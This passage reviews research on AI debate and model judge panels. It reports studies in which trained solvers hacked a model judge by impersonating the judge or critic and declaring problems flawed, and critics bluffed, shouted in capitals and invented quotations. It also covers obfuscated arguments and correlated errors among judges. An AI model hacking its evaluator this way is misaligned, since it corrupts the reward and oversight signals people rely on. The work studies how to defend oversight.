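The judges had little else to go on, and they found the culprit about half the time overall, 63% when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Style may matter less when the evidence is clearer. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but each story kept the same order throughout, so the two figures also come from different pairs of stories. The six models did better on the pair that people did worse on, which makes story difficulty a less likely explanation, though four stories are too few to rule it out.

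Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the trick may have protected them, but they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people may be readier to call a side biased once they have rejected it. The debates built on fallacies also passed a language model's quality check, which required both sides of every debate to score at least 27 out of 30 on a rubric that covered evidence and logic.

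### Letting training find the tricks

Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the model could learn tricks through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses a model's verdicts as the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems while a weaker model, kept frozen, judged whether its final answers were right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor.

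In the debate version, a second copy of the solver acted as a critic. It described the solution's flaws to the judge and earned the share of votes that the solver lost. Kenton and colleagues used the right answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the solver for being right.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in comments added to its solutions, and about 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. It also learned to sound authoritative and to declare problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

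With a critic, these behaviours mostly didn't develop, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| What the solver's reward depended on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.63% |
| The judge's verdict after reading a critique | 74.74% |
| The right answer | 77.30% |

Rewarding right answers gives a rough ceiling. Kenton and colleagues measure how much of the distance to that ceiling the critic made up:

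$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

"45% of the gap recovered" therefore means a gain of about two percentage points. The percentage is also uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its interval, the same two points would be 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important than the higher peak, which seems right because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

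One of their side experiments suggests why judge hacking is so easy to learn. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The reason may be that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while each mathematics problem needs its own method.

### When the critic does the hacking

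The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Even then, the critic used bold text and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. At 150 words it sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy held up.

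Telling the critic to be honest made no difference in the end. One version of the prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because it got no reward for agreeing. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic began to bluff and made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped this weaker judge a lot, although the solver also began to write in capitals and make accusations.

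In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result from a similar experiment with easier mathematics problems. Their solver also became more accurate, and with a weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. When each side had two turns, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge. These results come from one training run per setup.

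Kenton and colleagues suggest that the starting model in this experiment was already too good at the problems, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. That may explain part of the difference, and the word limits probably explain some of it too, since without them Kenton's critic also overpowered the judge. Both teams found that a critic rewarded only for rejections learns to seek them by any means, but they disagree about whether the judge can withstand such a critic.

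A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions are still four times as likely to be accepted, so the solver has a reason to improve. But if 70% of solutions are correct, the judge is right only 42.5% of the time, and 66% of the solutions it rejects are correct. If the critic then learns to win every time, right and wrong solutions receive the same reward, and the solver can no longer learn from it.

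Whether a dishonest critic matters therefore depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue as hard as possible whatever the truth. They keep only the solver's first answer after training, so they can tolerate a lying critic as long as the solver improves. Someone who uses a debate to decide whether a model is safe needs the verdict to be right, so a judge that rejects most correct answers has failed.

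A critic that can identify the right answer can also struggle to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained on the right answers could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. In the terms used for human groups, the right answer was not very demonstrable to this judge.

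Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, imitated training by generating many answers and keeping the ones the judge preferred. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to hack, but optimizing the critic as well as the solver added almost nothing. In Kenton's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Picking the best of many samples can't produce behaviour the original model would almost never show, so the first result may not carry over to heavier training.

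### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win politely, with short, checkable statements. Barnes and Christiano (2020) discovered this while running debates between people about physics problems, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

In a debate over whether 8,633 is prime, a standard test shows the honest debater that it isn't, without revealing what divides it. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two supporting statements: no number from 2 to 46 divides it, and no number from 47 to 92 does. (If 8,633 isn't prime, it must have a factor from 2 to 92.) The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but not which one. Whichever it challenges, the dishonest debater splits that range again, and the honest debater will probably end up disputing a number that isn't a factor.

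Anyone can find that 89 divides a number this small by trying all the candidates. When a number is hundreds of digits long, the test is still quick, but no one knows a fast way to find a factor. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning that debater won't help. The honest side could win the earlier debate about the number of primes below a million because it knew the correct count for every part of the range.

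The honest debater can't just tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long, sound argument. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime-number trick would work in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. But they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and saw no easy way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and sometimes needed the judge to be at least 99% sure of a single step. A safety argument that depends on every one of its dozens of steps could hide a flaw in the same way, even if its authors believed it.

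### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely it thinks each answer is.
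2. The prover breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover gets points for correctly saying in which direction the estimator was wrong, and more points the larger the estimator's error. It loses points if it gets the direction wrong. It also gets a small reward at the start if the estimator agrees with its answer.

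Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of a huge number into ten ranges and claims that all ten are empty. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a factor. It can say that each range is 90% likely to be empty and also that they can't all be empty. The prover doesn't know which range is the exception, so it can only pick one and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten it is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average it no longer gains anything by hiding the flaw.

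An honest prover can still win under two main conditions. It must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the claims can't make the conclusion much less reliable. Formally, an argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong.

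Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The conclusion that most studies support the drug has a $\rho$ of 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true has a $\rho$ of 100. With a 1% chance of error in each step, it could happen that exactly one step always fails, which would make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

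If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true answers along with false ones. This is safer than accepting false answers, but it could rule out many safety arguments, which often depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical steps and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, though Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

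The proof has other limits. The estimator's work grows roughly as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each split. For three claims, $2^{3q}$ is 512, and for ten it is about a billion. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong on a particular question. The paper's first version also had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

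There is hardly any evidence so far on whether models can learn to play this way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models of one to eight billion parameters on questions about long stories, and neither side learned much. The claims often had little to do with the argument they were supposed to support, and in a sample transcript the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou think the problem isn't only the models' size. But models that can't break a question into sensible parts aren't a fair test of the protocol, and the experiment didn't measure obfuscation.

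### When the human answer is wrong

Every version of debate ends with someone judging a small claim, and the theory generally depends on this judgment being right apart from random errors. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, proposed a way to relax this assumption. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. The critic may then choose up to 1% of questions and overrule the human answers to them. If the other debater can still win, its argument doesn't depend on any small set of human judgments.

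The problem is deciding what the 1% is a percentage of. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate towards those questions. A reader of the proposal raised the opposite worry: the few judgments relevant to any one debate are a tiny share of all possible questions, so the critic could overrule all of them and no true claim would win. Nobody knows the right percentage either. Developers could estimate it by having teams of experts recheck a sample of answers, or could raise it until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the highest percentage at which debates stay useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

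### Choices for someone running a debate

Word limits are easy to impose and have the best evidence behind them, at least for critics facing a model judge. In Kenton's experiment, limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, so the exact number may not matter much. But a limit may leave a critic unable to explain a subtle flaw. One compromise is to keep critiques short but let critics point to a specific line or log entry, which the judge then reads in full. The organizer can also remove bold formatting and capitals before the judge reads the critiques. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it removes nothing that bears on the answer.

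Taking the last word away from the critic is worthwhile, and Wells and colleagues suggest doing so by having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They also suggest penalizing the critic when the solver can show that an objection was spurious. To guard against debaters who change what they mean halfway through, Barnes and Christiano saved a copy of the debater when it made a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no access to what was said afterward, so it can't choose a meaning to fit the later arguments.

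In an evidence-only round, both sides give the judge quotations, test results or log entries before any argument. Liu's study offers some reason to expect this to help. People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though physical evidence may have been more useful in the easier stories. But Liu's debates already began with a round of bare facts, and the tricks still worked. The judge should therefore write down a provisional verdict and a probability after the evidence round. If the arguments then change the verdict, the judge should be able to name the fact or reasoning step that changed it.

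To find out whether a particular judge is vulnerable, the organizer can copy Liu's design. This means taking debates with known answers, rewriting one side at a time in a manipulative style, and doing so for the true side as often as for the false one. Testing only the false side can mislead, as this invented example shows:

| How often the judge picks the true side | Judge swayed by style | Judge confused by style |
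|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 70% | 70% |
| False side manipulated | 62% | 62% |
| True side manipulated | 78% | 62% |

The first judge favors whoever uses the trick, so training against that judge would teach debaters to use it. The second judge does worse when the writing is bad, and a plain-language rule would probably fix that. Reliably telling 62% from 78% takes about 125 verdicts on each version, which are easy to get from a model judge but expensive to get from people. The organizer should also report how many rewritten debates were discarded, and why.

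A test like this covers only the tricks someone thought to include. Liu and colleagues chose theirs from published research on bias, and they didn't include impersonating the judge, which Kenton's solver came to rely on almost every time. Anyone who trains debaters should read transcripts from late in training, add any new tricks they find to the test, and run it again.

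## Combining the verdicts of several judges or models

A debater that has learned to exploit one judge's weakness may fail with a judge who doesn't share it, which is a good reason to show the same debate to several judges. Someone then has to turn their answers into one verdict. There are four common ways to go about it:

1. Majority vote. The judges don't talk, and the most common answer wins.
2. Confidence-weighted vote. The judges don't talk, but each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence. If two judges choose A with a confidence of 30 out of 100 and a third chooses B with a confidence of 80, B wins by 80 to 60. Designers of AI systems sometimes base the weights on how consistently a model kept its answer, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026).
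3. Discussion without required agreement. The judges talk, and then each answers separately.
4. Discussion to consensus. The judges talk until they agree on one answer.

### People who vote or talk after a debate

Carro and colleagues tried the first three methods with people. For the votes, they formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, each of people who had separately read the same debate. With a plain majority vote, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With a confidence-weighted vote, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant.

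Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for plain voting. The difference is small, but weighting may still be worthwhile because people who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Those with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

Voting also makes the effect of the debate look larger than it was. Among all the people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. If their errors were independent, the accuracy of three-person majorities would have risen from 48% to 63%, because a vote magnifies any advantage over guessing. The vote therefore added about four points to a single judge's accuracy, roughly as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Because there were only 72 groups, the true accuracy of the weighted vote could be anywhere from about 54% to 75%.

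Then 127 of the participants discussed their debate by text for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four. Of these, 80 (63.0%) were right before the discussion and 79 (62.2%) were right after it. Six switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

These figures show that talking added nothing to what people had got from the debate. One likely reason is that everyone in a group had read the same transcript and had few new facts to offer. The discussion figures score individuals, while the voting figures score groups, so comparing them doesn't show that voting beats discussion by three points. In a third arrangement, 105 people talked with two models that argued for opposite answers. The number of people who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be chance.

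### Why copies of a model are not separate voters

Copies of one model have the same training, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the rest. Their answers differ only because of their instructions and the random sampling of words.

Statisticians describe this overlap with an effective number of votes. If $n$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $r$, they are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

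independent votes. To see why, suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1. The average of $n$ independent errors has a variance of $1/n$. If the errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance is $(1+(n-1)r)/n$, which is what a smaller number of independent judges would give. The formula above is that smaller number.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time. Seven judges with that correlation count as only 1.75 independent votes. A hundred count as 1.98, and the total stays below 2 however many judges are added.

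How much the overlap matters depends on the type of mistake. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions separately and vote. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 81% for one copy to 99% for the vote. On professional medicine questions, it stayed at 79%. Arithmetic errors are often random slips, and two copies that slip will usually get different wrong answers, which splits the wrong vote. But a medical fact the model never learned is missing from every copy. Many safety verdicts are yes-or-no, which leaves only one wrong answer, so wrong votes can't split.

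Combining different models can add little accuracy, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Models from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

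The panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on 9% of those. If the judges had been independent, only about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The panel was right on only 63% of the other questions, so a unanimous verdict from such a panel deserves more trust than a split one, but much less than agreement among nine independent judges would.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were still worth only about two votes on similar questions. Voting can still help when this number is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. With a vote, the organizer also doesn't need to know which judge is best, which would require testing the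 judges on questions with known answers.

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence questions. But this estimate comes from a simulation that treated the majority's answer as correct. Any mistake that most people shared was counted as the right answer, which biases the comparison in people's favor.

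### Panels of models that discuss a debate

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three or seven models. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the others, the members came from five different models and were given different personal backgrounds to imitate. Each model read a debate and answered. In the discussion panels, the models then exchanged views over three rounds.

As in the single-judge experiments, the instructions gave each model a true or a false general belief about the topic. The majority started with the true belief in half of the panels and with the false one in the other half. A panel that always followed its majority's starting belief would score about 50%, so the changes between columns matter more than the scores themselves.

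| Panel | Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | No discussion |
| Three copies | Confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | No discussion |
| Three copies | Discussion, agreement not required | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies | Discussion to consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies | Discussion, agreement not required | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
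| Seven judges from five models | Discussion, agreement not required | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The only two significant changes in the table are the fall from 49.0% to 44.0% under forced consensus and the rise from 58.3% to 64.3% in the mixed panels.

The fall in accuracy is partly due to how the panels were scored. Of 386 panels, 24 went from a right majority to a wrong result and 5 went the other way. But about 16 panels never agreed, and Carro and colleagues counted those as wrong, so deadlocks could account for up to two-thirds of the 24. A deadlocked panel hasn't endorsed a wrong answer, and a supervisor could treat the deadlock as a reason to look more closely. The result is a good argument against requiring consensus, but weaker evidence that requiring it leads models to accept false answers.

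The mixed panels' rise in accuracy is encouraging, but they gained only three points over the whole procedure because their accuracy had slipped after the debate. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with mixed panels, so a vote without discussion might have done just as well.

### When a correct minority gives way

In the three-copy panels that didn't have to agree, models in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for models in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority models changed their answer 54% of the time and majority models 5%.

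Following the majority can make individual judges more accurate without improving the panel's verdict. If two of three judges are right and the third joins them, average individual accuracy rises from 67% to 100%, but the verdict stays the same. If two are wrong and the third joins them, the panel loses the disagreement that was its only sign of a possible error. Studies that score only individuals can therefore mistake conformity for learning.

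Carro and colleagues also compared minority judges who were right with minority judges who were wrong:

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, the models that were right gave way more often, even though they had been slightly more confident. This would weaken the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Carro and colleagues suggest it may instead have arisen because models given a false belief held on to it more firmly.

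Mixed panels showed the reverse pattern, and for panels of seven the difference from panels of identical models was clearly significant. Models with different training may have different information, which would let a correct judge contribute something new. But the models in mixed panels were also less likely to adopt the false belief, so they may have abandoned it more readily because they held it only weakly, rather than because of a better argument.

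### Whether discussion among models adds anything to a vote

Researchers have been running discussions among models for several years, using the round-robin format that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. The groups often beat a single model, but they usually end with a vote, and the vote alone could explain the gain.

Choi and colleagues separated the two on seven sets of questions, using groups of five copies:

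| Model | One copy | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Both models did best when they voted without any discussion. Discussion did the most damage on arithmetic, which is surprising because anyone can check the steps. Two rounds of discussion lowered the accuracy of Qwen's vote from 99% to 76%. These are small, old models, however. With a larger version of Qwen, the vote was right on about 94% of school mathematics problems with or without discussion.

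Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Suppose a model's confidence in the right answer is $p$, as if it had already seen $A$ answers and a share $p$ of them were right. It then reads $n$ answers from other copies, each of which is right with probability $p$. On average, its new confidence is

$$\frac{Ap+np}{A+n}=p$$

A single discussion can make the copies' answers better or worse, but on average discussion does neither. It also makes the answers more alike, so their errors are less likely to cancel out in a later vote.

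This conclusion depends on the assumption that models count one another's answers and ignore the reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a majority vote. The proof requires, among other conditions, that at least one model start with a response that fits the truth better than any falsehood. The two theories are compatible. Discussion helps if more participants switch to right answers than to wrong ones, as happens when people solve logic puzzles together. Otherwise, it mostly spreads whichever answer is already common. Choi and colleagues showed how large the benefit could be by preventing copies from changing a right answer. Accuracy rose to about 83%, but this method requires already knowing the answers.

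The best method may also depend on the task. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven ways for models to reach a decision. Voting improved results by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus improved them by 2.8% on tasks that mainly require knowledge. Extra rounds of discussion before a vote made results worse.

The closest experiment to a jury is *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested 16 small models on whether a solution to a problem was correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55%. In discussions of up to five rounds, no group beat its strongest member. The best group used a single model and was right 87.0% of the time, 0.8 points less than that model working alone. Groups of different models fell at least 3.3 points short of their strongest member. Laddha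 and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can easily replace a right answer. The judges were also given the correct answer for comparison, so the experiment is weak evidence about questions where a judge might need a fact from someone else.

Hidden profiles test that situation directly. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts them for groups of models, using only tasks that a single model can solve when it has all the facts. Groups of models still repeat many of the failures of human groups, according to *Consilience* (2026). With models, unlike with people, a developer can often fix this easily by copying all the facts into one prompt. When there is too much material for one prompt, models can read separate parts and list what they find,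 and every judge can then receive the full list. Copies of one model are useful for this work because a copy that has read a different part can contribute different facts, even if it would make the same errors of judgment.

### How far the human results carry over to models

After a debate, discussion among people or among copies of Claude raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Voting worked better for people than for the copies, mainly because the debate had already made individual people more accurate and voting magnified that gain. The debate had not made the copies more accurate.

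People's confidence was a reasonable guide to who was right, at least after reading a debate, but the models' confidence depended more on the belief assigned in their instructions than on whether they were right. Carro and colleagues estimate that models were 10 points more confident in answers that matched the assigned belief, and 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. Models given a false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so weighting their votes by confidence would favour the error. Training could leave a false belief in every copy of a model, even though few developers would plant one on purpose.

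### Choosing a method

A private vote is the sensible default for both people and models. If the judges may know different facts, they can share those facts before they vote. Judges shouldn't have to agree, and the final report should include how the votes were split.

Before adding more models to a panel, the organizer should measure how much the models' errors overlap. This takes questions with known answers, and about 200 were enough for a stable estimate in Kohli's data. The same questions show whether the panel beats its best member. If it doesn't, the money is better spent on that member alone, or on a person who checks the cases where the models disagree.

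The most accurate models may not make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with weaker models whose errors were less similar. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose the replacements and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gain on new questions could well be smaller. Errors may also be more correlated on the questions that matter most. Judges whose errors differ on ordinary test questions could still all miss the same form of deception if none of them has seen an example of it.

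## Assessing an alignment proposal through discussion

A panel's verdict on whether a program has a bug can be checked by running the program, but there is usually no such way to check a verdict on an alignment proposal. The proposal's author may never have tried it, and the AI system it is for may not exist yet. Discussion is an obvious way to assess such a proposal, and some researchers now have models discuss proposals.

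### Three models argue about a proposal

*Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) sets out a complete protocol for assessing an alignment proposal through discussion. The test case was Cox's own framework, Viral Collaborative Wisdom, which treats alignment as a relationship between people and AI systems instead of a control problem. The framework draws on Gandhi, negotiation methods and research into how communities manage shared resources.

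Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o took turns as the Proposer, who defended the framework, and the Responder, who criticised it. Every model faced each of the others in both roles, which made six dialogues. In all six, Claude also served as Monitor, assessing each exchange for argument quality, honesty, depth and progress towards synthesis, and as Translator, summarising the exchange in plain language.

The participants all received a 4,963-word introduction to the framework. Each dialogue then ran for six turns, with one message from each side per turn, for 72 messages in total. The prompts changed as the dialogue went on:

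| Phase | What the Proposer had to do | What the Responder had to do | Average message length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (turns 1–2) | Present the framework and answer first objections | Raise fundamental criticisms | 6,628 characters |
| Middle (turns 3–5) | Go deeper into how it would work | Evaluate the answers and press harder | 9,414 characters |
| Synthesis (turn 6) | Explore common ground and possible changes | Say where the two agree and what is still in dispute | 6,516 characters |

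The prompts also told the Responder not to give up honest criticism for the sake of apparent agreement.

Cox's main argument for the method is that different models raise different objections, so an author who consults only one will miss some. Claude's objections were mostly about how to tell an AI system that had developed good values from one that had learned to imitate them. Gemini raised the risk that AI systems would absorb the biases of the people they talked to. GPT-4o objected that dialogue with many stakeholders might not keep up with a fast AI system.

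Cox also argues that the dialogues became deeper, citing a 42% increase in message length between the early and middle phases, and that they produced new ideas. In one dialogue, Claude suggested that the framework might be useful for current and near-term systems even if it couldn't align a superintelligent one.

### How much the dialogues support

The objections are useful. Telling real values from imitated ones is a serious problem for the framework, and its author can work on that problem without trusting the model that raised it.

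The evidence that the models complement one another is weaker. Each was the Responder in only two dialogues, which is too few to separate a model's habits from chance. The paper's abstract credits GPT-4o with the concern about bias and Gemini with the concern about scale, but the results section quotes Gemini on bias and GPT-4o on scale. Cox reports that all three main concerns arose with more than one Responder. Dialogues between copies of the same model, which Cox suggests as a next step, would help show what the mix of models adds.

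It's also unclear whether the models needed to talk to each other. Cox didn't collect independent first judgments, so we can't tell which objections the Responders would have raised anyway. Asking each model separately for its ten best objections would be much cheaper and might find just as many. *rTaste* (2026) tested a related question by having AI agents read a new paper and propose inexpensive experiments. On average, a team of agents didn't propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. A team of different models might do better, but someone would have to test that.

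Message length is a poor measure of depth. The prompts for the middle phase asked both sides to go deeper, and a model can comply by writing more. In Steyvers' experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making them better at spotting wrong ones. Counting the new objections in each turn, or the claims the Proposer withdrew, would be more informative.

The final turn has a similar problem, because its prompts called for common ground. Gemini ended one dialogue "now convinced that VCW represents a significant advance", while in another Claude called the same framework "significantly oversold". Cox takes the continued criticism as a sign that the models weren't just being agreeable, but the Responders also had instructions to keep criticising. Without ground truth, we can't say which verdict was better.

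Claude took part in four of the six dialogues and monitored all of them. To check that the Monitor was consistent, Cox had three copies of Claude assess the same excerpt, and all three identified the same main pattern. Their agreement doesn't show that the assessment was accurate, though, because copies of a model tend to share their errors. Claude also helped to design the experiment, analyse the transcripts and draft the paper. Cox discloses all of this, so readers can allow for it.

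The framework's name was one thing in the experiment that had a known right answer. In pilot runs, the models wrote "Cooperative" instead of "Collaborative" 90 times out of 93. After Cox added a note to the prompts, they got it wrong 3 times out of 93. Cox could find this error, fix it and confirm that the fix worked, but the dialogues provide no way to check whether the framework would align an AI system.

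Cox acknowledges several other limits. The experiment covered one framework and three models from Western companies, six turns may have been too few, and no human experts evaluated the dialogues. The most interesting limit is that the models spent much more time on the framework's procedures than on its claim that AI systems have selfish reasons to keep humanity flourishing, since people are a source of future training data. The argument that the framework could work for superintelligent systems relies heavily on this claim. Anyone who uses a dialogue like this should list the claims the proposal depends on and check whether the models challenged each one.

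### When experts argue about AI risk

Two projects gave human experts months to argue about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That question is broader than whether one alignment proposal works, but it is about as hard to check.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in dangers such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants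 had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

The institute followed this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between two groups:

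| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

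Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't seem to explain it either. The participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

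A crux can matter a lot to someone even if resolving it will probably change their opinion very little. The institute gives the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and would lower it to 6.2% if a certain event happened. The event has only a 20% chance of happening, so the person will most likely end up at 29.7%.

Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted real demonstrations of danger. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction, and was more willing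 to trust arguments with many steps.

American voters in Dallas changed their views much more in a single weekend than participants in the AI project did. One likely reason is that many of the voters were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the AI project included people who had focused on the subject for years. Nobody in the AI project could demonstrate that their side was right, either.

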